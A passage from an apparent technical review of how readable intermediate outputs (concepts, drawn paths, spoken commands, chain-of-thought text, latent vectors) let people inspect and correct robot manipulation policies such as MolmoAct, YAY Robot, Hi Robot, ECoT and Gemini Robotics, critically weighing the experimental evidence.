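Human labels can also keep a symbol's meaning fixed throughout training. A concept bottleneck is a network that first predicts named facts, such as whether the gripper is holding something, and then makes its decision based on those predictions. A person can read and change the predictions. *ConceptTree* (2026) applies this design to robot manipulation and uses a decision tree for the second stage, so people can also follow how the predictions lead to a decision.

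*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives an example of such an edit in a network that predicts what a scene will look like. Switching the concept "Moka Pot" off and "Pan" on made the pots fade from the predicted image and a pan appear. The concepts clearly affected this prediction, but the example doesn't show whether a similar edit would redirect a robot arm.

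A labelled concept can still carry extra information. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting several concepts at once can make a standard network's answers worse. The values that represent a concept may also contain unrelated details of the input, which the second stage has learned to use and a correction removes. Corrections worked better in networks trained to limit this extra information.

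A symbol can also keep its meaning but have little effect on the robot's actions. *ARC* (2026) examined policies trained to produce written reasoning or subtasks, and found that the part computing the action attended mainly to the image and very little to the text. When the training text instead explained why the situation called for the upcoming movement, that part attended to the text much more. Attention is only indirect evidence of the text's effect, though, and a better test would be to edit the text and see whether the action changes.

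### MolmoAct: a path the user can redraw

A path drawn on the camera image needs no vocabulary. In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to produce a coarse depth map, then up to five points showing where the gripper will go, and then the movement. To make the training labels, they had a vision-language model locate the gripper in every frame of a demonstration, then used the gripper's later positions as the path for the current frame. The path's meaning therefore comes from the gripper's positions in the image, much as the meaning of RT-H's phrases comes from the labelling rule.

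The steering experiment used one clean bowl and one dirty bowl. An ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl" sent the robot towards one of them, and the team then tried to redirect it to the other with a drawn line or a new instruction. Ten participants supplied the wording for the 15 instruction trials. The paper doesn't state who drew the lines. A trial scored 0.5 if the robot headed for the correct bowl, 0.85 if it grasped the bowl and 1 if it lifted it. The team also tested π0-FAST, another VLA, with new instructions.

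| Policy and correction | Headed for the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MolmoAct, drawn line | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 0.75 |
| MolmoAct, new instruction | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.41 |
| π0-FAST, new instruction | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.13 |

Lee and colleagues call the 0.75 a success rate, but the robot completed the task in fewer than half of the trials. The line probably does have an advantage over words despite the small sample, since it scored higher in eight of the 15 trials and lower in none.

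The comparison favoured the drawn line because the new instructions had to differ from the training instructions, while the team had prepared the robot for drawn lines by recording half of its demonstrations along unusual routes. The only two instructions that led to a lift were "lift up the dirty bowl" and "pick up the bowl that is dirty", which are close to the training task of picking up the dirty bowl. Still, real users will also choose their own words, and other policies also have trouble with changed instructions. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that naming a different object in the instruction doesn't consistently redirect the robot.

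A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't test whether MolmoAct follows its own path. The software paints the user's line onto the camera image, and the policy computes the movement from that image and the instruction, skipping the depth map and the path. The team trained this method separately, with as many examples in the first training stage as it used for the normal method. A robot could therefore follow every drawn line and still ignore the paths it generates. Testing that would require replacing the five points the policy generates with the user's points, without changing the image.

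In more than 1,000 blind votes, people preferred the paths MolmoAct generated to those of three other models, including GPT-4o. But the paths were drawn on pictures from the internet and no robot followed them, so the votes measure how plausible the paths looked.

A line on a flat image also leaves out depth. Lee and colleagues observed that the robot often followed the line in the image but moved too far towards or away from the camera. They add that drawn lines still couldn't guide it through more complicated tasks.

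Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MolmoAct2* that earlier reasoning policies were too slow for real-time control because they had to generate hundreds of symbols, or whole images, before each movement. The reasoning version of their model, the successor to MolmoAct, drops the path and keeps only the depth map, a grid of 100 squares that each hold one of 128 codes. It updates only the squares where the image has changed.

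These codes come from vector quantisation, like LISA's, but each set corresponds to a depth map, so nobody has to infer its meaning from word counts. Someone looking at the map could notice if the network placed a bowl too close to the camera. But the map doesn't show where the arm will go next, and an operator could hardly correct it by typing in new codes. At the start of the final training stage, the action part almost ignores the depth codes, and it learns during that stage how much they should influence the movement.

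## YAY Robot and Hi Robot: correcting the next step by voice

Almost anyone can tell a robot what to do next, while few people could correct it by editing a depth map. Some robots can act on what a person says because they divide control between two policies. Every few seconds, a high-level policy produces a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy turns it into movements. Because the low-level policy takes ordinary language as input, a person can replace the high-level policy's instruction by speaking.

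In the notation used earlier, the design is

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, z)

where z is the instruction. RT-H also gives the task g to its action step. Here the low level doesn't receive g, so the task can influence the movement only through the instruction. The camera image o still reaches the low level directly, so this isn't a strict bottleneck.

### YAY Robot: recording corrections along with the task

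*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes YAY Robot, a system for a pair of robot arms. The arms pack a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag, scoop ingredients into a bag to make trail mix, and scrub gummy sweets off a plate.

Watching videos of such long tasks to label where each step begins is slow, so the operators announced each step aloud before performing it by remote control, and speech-recognition software produced the labels. They pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. This let the team discard the movements just before each correction, so that the robot would learn the recovery without also learning the mistake.

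They also ran early versions of the robot, noted what operators wished they could tell it, and recorded demonstrations of those corrections. The bag-packing data contained 41,517 labelled steps with 1,054 different commands, including small adjustments such as shaking the bag. The low-level policy's training data therefore included many of the corrections that users would later want to make.

Every four seconds, the high level uses recent camera images to pick the best-fitting command from the training data. To intervene, a user says "stop" and then gives a command such as "move to the left". The software sends the user's command to the low level in place of the predicted one and saves it with the images from that moment and the two seconds before it. The team later retrained the high level on the original data plus these corrections and left the low level unchanged. After two or three rounds,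 the corrections contained only 4% to 11% as many steps as the original data, and nobody had demonstrated new movements.

### What the corrections achieved

Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each evaluation. The gains below are ranges across the stages of each task.

| Task and stages | Success before correction | Gain with live correction | Gain after retraining, without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
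| Bag packing: one, two, three items | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Trail mix: one, two, three ingredients | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Plate cleaning: plate and sponge ready, sweets removed | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

Before corrections, the robot never packed all three items. It packed them all in 25% to 50% of trials with live corrections, and in 20% to 45% on its own after retraining. The evidence is weaker for trail mix, where complete successes rose from four in 20 trials to seven or eight. Four successes in 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 42%, and eight with a rate from 22% to 61%.

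The retraining result helps show whether the words control the robot, because the low-level policy did not change and any improvement had to come through the instructions it received. Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely produced a correction, although the data contained plenty. Afterwards, it produced commands such as "open the gripper wider" before another attempt at a grasp.

Success fell by up to 30 points when the team replaced the high level with a fixed list of commands, taken from the best sequence in earlier runs. This also suggests that the low level follows its instructions, since one that ignored them would have done equally well with the list. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also did badly as the high level. Its reasoning was plausible, but it made spatial errors, such as issuing a command to lower a gripper that was already touching the table.

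The live corrections are harder to interpret because saying "stop" interrupts the robot, and pausing and trying again might help regardless of what the user says next. The team didn't include a comparison in which users stopped the robot and then repeated its original command, which would have settled this. The speakers had no background in computer science or robotics research, which is encouraging for ordinary use. But operators from the same group had recorded the demonstrations, so the speakers probably knew which phrases worked.

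The robot often failed even when a person chose the commands. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come mainly from improving the low-level policy, which their corrections never change.

### OLAF: corrections that disappear into the training data

An earlier system, OLAF, did use verbal corrections to change the policy that moves the arm (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*). That policy is small and computes movements from camera images and the arm's position, with no language input. A user who sees a mistake stops the robot and types what it should have done, such as moving left to reach the tomato sauce.

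GPT-4 then receives this correction, the positions of the gripper and objects as numbers, and a list of simple movements, and picks the movement that best fits the correction. The software adds that movement to the actions recorded just before the stop, because people usually need a second or two to notice an error. The team then retrains the policy on the altered recordings.

On four simulated tasks, this raised success by an average of 17.8 points over retraining on the same recordings without the alterations. The user's words account for only part of the gain. When GPT-4 picked movements without seeing the correction, success still rose by 9.4 points on average, because the object positions and the timing of the stop also gave it useful information. The words mattered most for fitting a square nut over a rod, where detailed corrections raised success from 44% to 59%.

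On a real arm, Liu and colleagues combined typed corrections with physical ones, in which a person took over the controls after the stop. In 34 trials per task, their policy succeeded 73.5% of the time on one task and 70.6% on the other, compared with 35.3% and 52.9% for a policy that learned from the same recordings without relabelling.

OLAF can improve a clumsy movement, which YAY Robot can't do. But the retrained policy produces no text, so users have to run it again to see whether the correction worked, and they can't redirect it by speaking while it moves. GPT-4 explains why it chose a movement as the training label, but this explanation doesn't describe what the retrained network computes. OLAF also needs accurate object positions, which came from the simulator or from separate pose-estimation software.

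### Hi Robot: turning a remark into an instruction

YAY Robot's users have to phrase a correction as a command that the low-level policy can carry out. "That's not trash" wouldn't work, because it doesn't specify a movement. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, handles such remarks by sending them to the high-level policy first.

Hi Robot's high level is a vision-language model that takes the camera images and the user's words and writes the next command. The low level is π0, a VLA built on the same vision-language model. The high level runs once a second and whenever the user speaks. Physical Intelligence explains that if someone says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table, the high level connects "that" with the object the robot is handling and infers that it doesn't belong in the bin. In one run, the robot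 responded by putting a bowl back down.

To get training examples of such conversations, the team cut demonstrations into steps of one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. They then gave another vision-language model the images and label for each step and had it generate what a user might have said beforehand. The generated remarks included requests, prohibitions, dietary restrictions and corrections.

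In YAY Robot, the user's words replace the command z, while in Hi Robot they become part of g, which the high level uses to compute a new z. Hi Robot users can therefore speak much more freely, but the extra step gives the robot a chance to misunderstand them. Displaying the new command would let the user catch some of these errors before the arm had moved far.

The high level can also generate a spoken reply, such as a promise to leave out the cheese. The software plays this reply to the user but removes it from the command before sending the command to the low level, which moves the arm. The reply therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave out the cheese.

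### What Hi Robot's scores measure

Shi and colleagues tested table clearing, sandwich making and grocery shopping on three robots, running 20 trials of each method on each task. The requests included "bus all the yellowish things", and users sometimes interrupted with new instructions. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running gave two scores. Instruction accuracy is the share of high-level commands that fit both the user's request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place.

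Hi Robot mainly compares its system with three others: GPT-4o as the high-level model, π0 without a high-level model, and π0 with an expert typing commands. Hi Robot made more progress than GPT-4o on every task, and its instruction accuracy was over 40% higher on average. GPT-4o often lost track once the robot began handling objects, giving commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". π0 alone didn't respond to remarks during the task. Training it on the imagined conversations didn't close the gap with Hi Robot, so the separate instruction step itself seems to help.

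Instruction accuracy doesn't measure whether the arm followed the command. Because π0 alone produces no commands, the evaluator had to infer the intended step from the arm's behaviour, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

Task progress is more useful here. Hi Robot, GPT-4o and the expert all used the same low-level policy, so differences in their progress came from the commands. The policy was nearly flawless with the expert's commands, whereas YAY Robot often failed even with human commands, though the tasks and robots also differed. The expert also chose commands likely to succeed, so the policy's performance may not extend to arbitrary commands.

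### What later systems kept

Later robots still produce a readable next step, but other parts of their design have changed. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), π0.5 combines both levels in one model, which predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then computes actions from it. *τ0-VLA* (2026) keeps the levels separate and adds a memory of what the robot has done. Its high level can also use extra computation on a difficult choice before passing a subtask to the low level.

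Hi Robot's two levels are matched to each other's abilities only through their training examples, so the high level can give a command that the low level carries out badly. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this with a system that estimates each candidate subgoal's chance of success before choosing one.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a low-level policy that can receive the overall task, a subtask from a person or a high-level policy, and generated pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. They added the pictures because "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. But when the policy also follows pictures, someone who reads only the subtask no longer sees everything that directs the robot.

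Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) uses the training method from YAY Robot under the name "coaching". The company's web page about the system shows a robot trying to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot completed only part of the task when it was just told what the task was, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company trained a high-level policy on the person's instructions, and the robot then performed the task without help. These are video demonstrations, so they don't establish how reliably the method works.

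### When the low level follows the scene instead

A correction works only if the low-level policy acts on it. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* that developers usually train the language and action parts separately and then report success rates, which don't show whether the robot's movement matches the stated subtask.

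One simple way to check whether a policy uses its instruction is to remove it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, while OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, still succeeded 69.1% of the time. *LangForce* (2026) reports an even smaller difference on 24 other simulated tasks, where a policy trained without instructions scored 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. In such tests, a policy can largely infer the task from the scene. On the LIBERO tasks that share one scene, π0.5 succeeded only 10.2% of the time without instructions.

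Users who correct a robot often want it to do something unusual in a familiar scene, which is harder. Fang and colleagues wrote new instructions for existing LIBERO scenes. Given these instructions, π0.5 touched the named object 30.8% of the time and completed the new task 13.2% of the time. It completed the scene's old task instead 60.9% of the time. On one set of these tasks, removing the old task's object doubled average success across three policies, from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore kept the policies from completing some new tasks they were capable of.

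The problem also occurred on a real arm. The team gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration for each of the other two. When told to pick up the left-hand cup, it went for that cup in two of ten trials. When told to pick up the right-hand cup, it did so in three of ten.

Other policies do respond to the words, but without checking them against the scene. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 study, GR00T-N1.6 followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about colour. Training had paired "red" with a downward movement, and the arm still moved down when the red object was at the top.

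Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found a similar pattern in π0.5 and two related policies. When the instruction named a different object, these policies usually sent the arm to where that object had been during training. After the team moved the object, π0.5 reached it in only 42 of 200 trials. A test that edits the instruction and measures only how far the arm's path changes would miss this failure, because the path does change even when the arm doesn't go to the named object.

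To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5. Under a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. This fell to zero when the image-processing part could not use the instruction, and rose to 64 when the action part could not read the instruction directly. The instruction was helping the policy find the object through the image-processing part, but its direct connection to the action part was sending the arm to the old location. Blocking that connection made almost no difference when the objects were in their usual places, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the conflict.

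The low-level policies in YAY Robot and Hi Robot may respond more to commands than these figures suggest. They learned many short commands in the same surroundings, so the image alone was a weaker guide to what to do next. But neither team removed or swapped individual commands while keeping the scene fixed, so we don't know how much more responsive these policies are, if at all.

### Why the right instruction can still fail

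As with RT-H, the text can help show which level failed, but not why. If a robot closes its gripper on empty air after the instruction "pick up the sponge", it might have misjudged the distance, mistaken another object for the sponge or returned to a remembered location. In Zhang and colleagues' test with moved objects, the instruction was correct in all 200 trials, but π0.5 didn't reach the target in 158 of them.

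Knowing the cause of a mistake may not be enough to correct it either. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a vision-language model acting as the high level detected that the arm had reached for a mushroom instead of a hammer. When the model could issue only subtasks, it issued a command to drop the mushroom and then repeated "reach for the hammer", which led to the same mistake. When the low level also accepted motion commands, the model could direct the arm up and to the right, towards the hammer's handle.

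## Embodied chain-of-thought: written reasoning before every action

A supervisor can learn from a subtask what the robot should do next, and from a motion phrase which way it is about to move, but neither shows which object the robot has identified as the sponge. Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) combines the subtask, the motion, the objects and some reasons in one text. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to generate such a text before it moves. They report that this made the robot more capable, its failures easier to interpret and its behaviour easier to correct.

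The ECoT policy is a version of OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. It generates its reasoning in a fixed order:

1. Task: a fuller restatement of the instruction.
2. Plan: the steps needed to complete it.
3. Subtask: the step to carry out now, with a reason.
4. Move: a motion phrase such as "move left", with a reason.
5. Gripper: the gripper's position in the camera image, in pixels.
6. Objects: the name of each visible object and the coordinates of a box around it.

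The action follows as seven more tokens, the units in which a language model produces its output. The network generates one token at a time, so each part of the chain can depend on everything before it. If z₁ to z₆ stand for the six parts, the action step is

π(a | o, g, z₁, …, z₆)

As in RT-H, this step still receives the image o and the instruction g, so it could in principle ignore all six parts.

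### Reasons for moves already made

The training data were 60,000 demonstrations recorded by remote control. The recordings didn't include the operators' reasons for moving the arm, so Zawalski and colleagues had software write the reasoning for more than 2.5 million steps, which took seven days. A vision-language model described the scene, an object detector drew the boxes, and other models located the gripper. The motion phrases came from the recorded movements, as in RT-H.

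Google's Gemini 1.0 then received the instruction, the scene description and the list of motion phrases, and wrote the plan, the subtasks and the reasons. The prompt stated that the robot had completed the task by following an optimal policy, and asked Gemini to justify each movement and keep the reasoning consistent with what the robot had done. Gemini therefore already had the robot's movements when it wrote the reasons for them. If an operator had moved the arm left by mistake, Gemini would still have had to justify the move as a sensible step.

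Like EgoLAP's rationales, ECoT's training text explains the demonstrations after the fact, although the trained policy generates its own text before acting and can use it. How the training text was produced still affects how much a reader should trust each part. The motion phrase should predict the action well, as in RT-H. But a reason such as "the cup is below the arm" was written by a model that was given the arm's upcoming downward movement and only a written description of the scene. A policy trained on such sentences might learn to state whatever location fits the movement it is about to make.

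### Where the 28 points came from

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials of each policy on a real arm. The tasks included unfamiliar objects, spatial relations and indirect instructions such as "put the edible object in the bowl". They repeated the tasks with the camera in an unfamiliar position.

| Policy | Familiar camera view | Unfamiliar camera view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, trained on the same demonstrations | 44% | 30% |
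| RT-2-X, a larger VLA trained on more robot data | 47% | 48% |
| Plans and subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Full ECoT | 66% | 64% |

The paper's reported gain of 28 percentage points over OpenVLA is the average of two gains, 22 and 34 points. With this many trials, the true gain is probably between about 20 and 36 points, so ECoT's advantage is much better established than RT-H's lead over RT-2. Plans and subtasks alone account for 11 of the 28 points, and adding the motion phrases, the gripper position and the object boxes accounts for the other 17.

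### Reading a failure

When the team told the robot to pick up a screwdriver, it reached for a hammer. In its written reasoning, the box labelled as the screwdriver was around the hammer. This showed the researchers that the robot had mistaken one tool for the other, which RT-H's motion phrases couldn't have shown.

The bounding box may still not have caused the wrong movement. ECoT lists objects after the motion phrase, so the policy had already generated the phrase when it produced the box. The same misreading of the image could have led to both. The box is useful to an engineer either way because it suggests that the network confuses the two tools, but correcting only the box might not have made the attempt succeed.

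Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could generate one plan and carry out another. They write that the chains often correlate strongly with the actions, but support this with examples and don't count how many failures the chains explained. Conversely, *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) shows successful runs in which similar policies wrote chains with wrong or invented details. A supervisor who stopped the robot at every error in its text would sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded.

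Fluent text is an even weaker guide to performance on an unfamiliar robot. Zawalski and colleagues trained another version of the policy on data from many robots, but only one robot's data had reasoning annotations. When they started a chain with "TASK:", the policy completed it for other robots too, and it recognised their grippers and the objects around them. But in a simulation of one of those robots, the chains contained more errors, and the policy succeeded no more often than OpenVLA.

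### Correcting the chain

The correction test used three of the hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up unfamiliar objects and picking up something that wasn't yellow. A human operator could interrupt each attempt once with a comment in ordinary language, for example that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. Without this help, ECoT succeeded in 32% of attempts.

The operator commented on the robot's chain, and ChatGPT wrote a new one from the task, the latest chain and the comment. The software gave the new chain to the policy and kept it fixed for five steps. In one example, the robot had picked up the mushroom. In its chain, the cup was below the arm and the next move was downward. The operator commented that the cup was actually in front of the gripper.

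With one such correction per attempt, ECoT's success rate rose by 48 points to 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X also got one comment per attempt, which ChatGPT incorporated into their task instruction, but both improved less than ECoT.

This comparison makes the result more convincing than the one from YAY Robot's live corrections, which had no such control. The operator interrupted all three policies, so the interruption alone can't explain why ECoT gained more. Part of its advantage may still come from the format, because ECoT received the hint as text it had been trained to use, while the other two received a rewritten instruction that may have looked unlike any in their training data.

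It is also unclear which part of the new chain helped. ChatGPT had to follow a format that runs from the task to the motion phrase. If a comment about the cup became "move forward", the improvement might have come from that phrase alone and not from the plan or the reasons. Replacing one part at a time would have shown which part helped. The team tested only helpful corrections, so the result doesn't show what the arm does when the edited text conflicts with the scene. Two later studies made edits of that kind to DeepThinkVLA, another reasoning policy, which is covered in a section below.

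The test also doesn't show that people benefit from reading the chain. ChatGPT used the chain, but the operator may not have needed it, since anyone watching the arm head for the wrong corner could have said where the screwdriver was. Zawalski and colleagues don't describe the operator's experience, so it isn't clear how well a newcomer would do.

### Whether the robot needs the text when it acts

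Chen and colleagues considered three possible explanations for why ECoT improves performance. Learning to write the reasoning might give the network better internal representations of the scene. The text might make training easier by breaking a hard problem into simpler ones. Or a longer output might help just by giving the network more computation before it acts.

They trained several policies on the same demonstrations, varying how each one used the reasoning text. The simulated tests used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, in its standard form and in two harder versions. Each policy made 13,500 attempts in simulation. They then tested the four most informative policies on a real robot arm, with 111 trials each.

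| Policy | Use of reasoning text in training | Text when acting | Simulation | Real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard VLA | None | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full ECoT | Before every action | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Dropout | Before some actions, absent before others | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training | First text alone, then actions alone | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | Shown before some actions, but the network doesn't learn to write it | No | 70.3% | Not tested |
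| Co-training | Text and actions at the same time, in separate examples | No | 69.3% | Not tested |
| Filler | 100 to 300 empty tokens in place of text | Filler only | 63.4% to 63.9% | Not tested |

The filler made performance worse, so extra computation doesn't seem to explain ECoT's advantage, at least for the small network in the simulated tests. Better representations are the best-supported explanation, since the dropout policy matched full ECoT in simulation without writing any reasoning at run time.

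Text at run time seems to matter more on the real arm, where the training data are more varied. Full ECoT beat the standard policy by 27 points there, and the policy pre-trained on the text beat it by 19 without any text at run time. With so few trials, the 8-point difference between the two could be chance. The 17-point gap between full ECoT and the dropout policy is less likely to be chance. Without its text, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or hit obstacles, and Chen and colleagues suggest that writing out object boxes and reasons for each movement helps prevent such errors. When told to reach for a bottle of ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, full ECoT succeeded in six of nine attempts, the dropout policy in two and the pre-training policy in none.

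Most of the benefit can therefore survive without any text for a supervisor to read, so a rise in success after adding reasoning is poor evidence that the reasoning steers the robot. But a policy that performs equally well without its text might still follow the text when it is there. Chen and colleagues measured whether the robot needs its reasoning, not whether someone could redirect the robot by rewriting it.

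### Which kinds of text help

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), mostly by researchers at Xiaomi Robotics and Chinese universities, annotates almost a million robot recordings with reasoning. The researchers also trained policies on one kind of text at a time and tested them on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a policy trained without text. The second column is for policies first trained on real-robot recordings with automatically generated labels.

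| Text before the action | VLABench training only (from 19.0%) | With earlier training on real-robot data (from 25.2%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Current subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Reason for the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Movement, such as "move left 4 cm" | +4.1 | +2.0 |
| Gripper's current position | −0.7 | −5.6 |
| Gripper's future path | +4.8 | +1.4 |
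| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 |
| All of these | +8.2 | +2.5 |

Drops of around one point may be noise. The larger differences suggest that text helps when it describes the robot's upcoming movement, either in words or as a path through the image. Goals, plans and reasons didn't help by themselves, although adding reasons to the movement text raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points. This fits the earlier finding that ECoT with only plans and subtasks performed much worse than the full version.

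The movement text adds little to what a supervisor will see a moment later. The reasons would be more informative, but they contribute least to success, so a team that cares only about performance has little incentive to keep them or check that they are accurate.

The large losses for gripper positions and object boxes came from unreliable labels. Automatic labelling can place a box differently in two nearly identical images, so the policy learns inconsistent predictions. In the simulated benchmark, where the labels were close to exact, the losses were small. Detectors also produced ECoT's own boxes and gripper positions, which is another reason to be careful when using them to diagnose a failure.

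More annotated data didn't solve the problem for policies that write text and then act. After training on four robot datasets, such a policy did worse on all nine reported tests than one without this earlier training. The researchers think errors in the text carry over into the action. Their own policy, ERVLA, learns to write reasoning in about half of its training examples but acts without writing any. It succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on a harder variant of the LIBERO tasks, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning text.

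In a test on real robots, ERVLA succeeded 55% of the time, π0.5 53% and the original ECoT 24%. ERVLA's two-point lead over π0.5 means little. We also can't tell how much of ECoT's low score is due to its text, because it uses an older network and a different method of producing actions.

ERVLA is trained with a switch that turns written reasoning on or off. If the robot acts with reasoning off and someone then turns it on to find out why, the network performs a new computation that includes text. The resulting explanation may not match the computation that moved the arm.

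### What 350 tokens cost

OpenVLA generates seven tokens per step, and ECoT generates about 350. On the same graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured 3 to 4 actions per second for a standard VLA and 0.3 to 0.5 for ECoT. With a faster card and optimised software, ECoT reached 1 to 1.2 actions per second. Even at one action every two to three seconds, nobody could read every chain in full while the robot was working. A live supervisor would have to watch one or two lines, such as the subtask and the move, and leave the rest for later investigation.

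Zawalski and colleagues tried two ways to save time. One reuses the upper parts of the chain, such as the plan, for five steps, which made the robot 24% faster. The other runs two copies of the policy at once, one updating the plan while the other acts. This was 40% faster but doubled the computation. The success rate was 63% with a fresh chain at every step, 72% with reuse and 65% with two copies. With 25 trials of each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

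The main trials used the five-step method, so part of the text could describe an image from several steps earlier. This matters little for a plan that rarely changes, but a subtask can go out of date as soon as the gripper drops something.

A later version of ECoT generates the object boxes straight after the plan, so it can reuse them too, and runs 30% to 50% faster. It also predicts the gripper's next four positions, giving an operator a rough preview of the movement. It succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the original on the same trials, though the gap could be due to chance.

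### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Another way to save time is to keep an intermediate reasoning step without writing it in words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is a poor fit for motor control. An instruction such as "first complete subtask 1" can stay the same over many action chunks, so it gives little guidance about the current one. Words are also bad at expressing exact positions and forces.

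The policy generates a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, and uses them to compute all the chunks in the coming stretch of movement. It never converts the vectors into text. To keep them from becoming a code that only this network can use, training includes a second copy of the network whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's. The second copy must also predict the correct movement from the same vectors, the image and the instruction.

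Wu and colleagues call the resulting reasoning "shareable" and "verifiable", meaning that other networks can share and verify it. The vectors pass the test if a second copy of the network can act on them, but this doesn't let a person check whether the robot has mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver. Because the two copies are closely related, the test also doesn't show that an independently trained policy could use the vectors.

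The policy performed better than π0.5, a strong baseline. Average success on a set of altered LIBERO tasks rose from 58.0% to 64.0%, and the gains were largest where the team had moved objects or changed the goal. On two real robots, the policy raised average success on subtasks by 40.4% and 26.3%. These results give designers a reason to give up readable text.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* lists several policies that compress their reasoning into vectors. Some systems try to translate such vectors back into words. The title of Fast-ThinkAct, one of the listed policies, describes its method as "verbalizable latent planning", meaning that the hidden plan can be put into words. The translation might be accurate, but even a fluent one could omit the information in the vectors that determined how the arm moved. Editing the translation would not change the robot's actions unless the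 system could also convert the new words back into vectors. The translation's accuracy and its use for control would therefore need separate tests.

### Gemini Robotics and its thinking traces

Google DeepMind kept the text readable in Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA that can control several kinds of robot. Parada (2025) writes in the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, that the model thinks before acting and "shows its process", and that this makes its decisions more transparent. Google DeepMind makes a similar claim on its product page.

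The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that generates a "thinking trace" and adds it to its own input before computing an action. In the example run, each trace contains a next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and a description of the motion. Because the robot is a humanoid, this description can cover both arms, both wrists, the hands, the head and the body. The next step is easy to read, but the motion description is a long list of small adjustments.

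The team ran the VLA on tasks with several steps, with its thinking traces switched on and off, and reported a "sizable improvement" in progress with them on. This is better evidence that text helps at run time than a comparison between separately trained policies, because only the traces changed. But like any deletion test, it can overstate how much the text matters, and it can't show whether a different trace would change the robot's actions.

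The evidence for interpretability is weaker. The report describes it as "qualitative" and says that the team could inspect the traces and predict the robot's next steps, and that this transparency improves trust and safety. In the example run, a water bottle slips from the robot's right hand and lands near its left, and the next trace describes picking it up with the left hand. The text matches the movement, but that doesn't show that the text guided it, because the toy robot's text also matched its movement and had no effect on its arm.

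For longer tasks, the team added Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a separate vision-language model that plans the task and gives the VLA written instructions. The thinking VLA alone made at most 44% progress on these tasks, while the combined system often came close to 80%. In the combined system, the planner made a wrong plan or issued a wrong instruction in 9% of cases, a step ended too early or too late in 4%, and the VLA failed to carry out its step in 9%. With the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner, planning failures rose to 25.5%. As in RT-H, the readable step between the two parts makes it easier to tell which one failed.

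The planner is also central to the next generation, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can talk to people and plan tasks that last several minutes. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots "must also think fast", and that the model can hand over movement to any VLA. If it sends the VLA written instructions, as version 1.5 does, a supervisor can read the plan whichever VLA is used, but how well those instructions predict the robot's movements will depend on the VLA.

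## Driving models: text that matches the action and text that moves it

Other researchers have tested what a driving model does when its text contradicts the scene. Neither the ECoT team nor the Gemini Robotics team ran this test on their policies. Driving models predict the car's path over the next few seconds as a list of points, so even a shift of a few centimetres is easy to measure.

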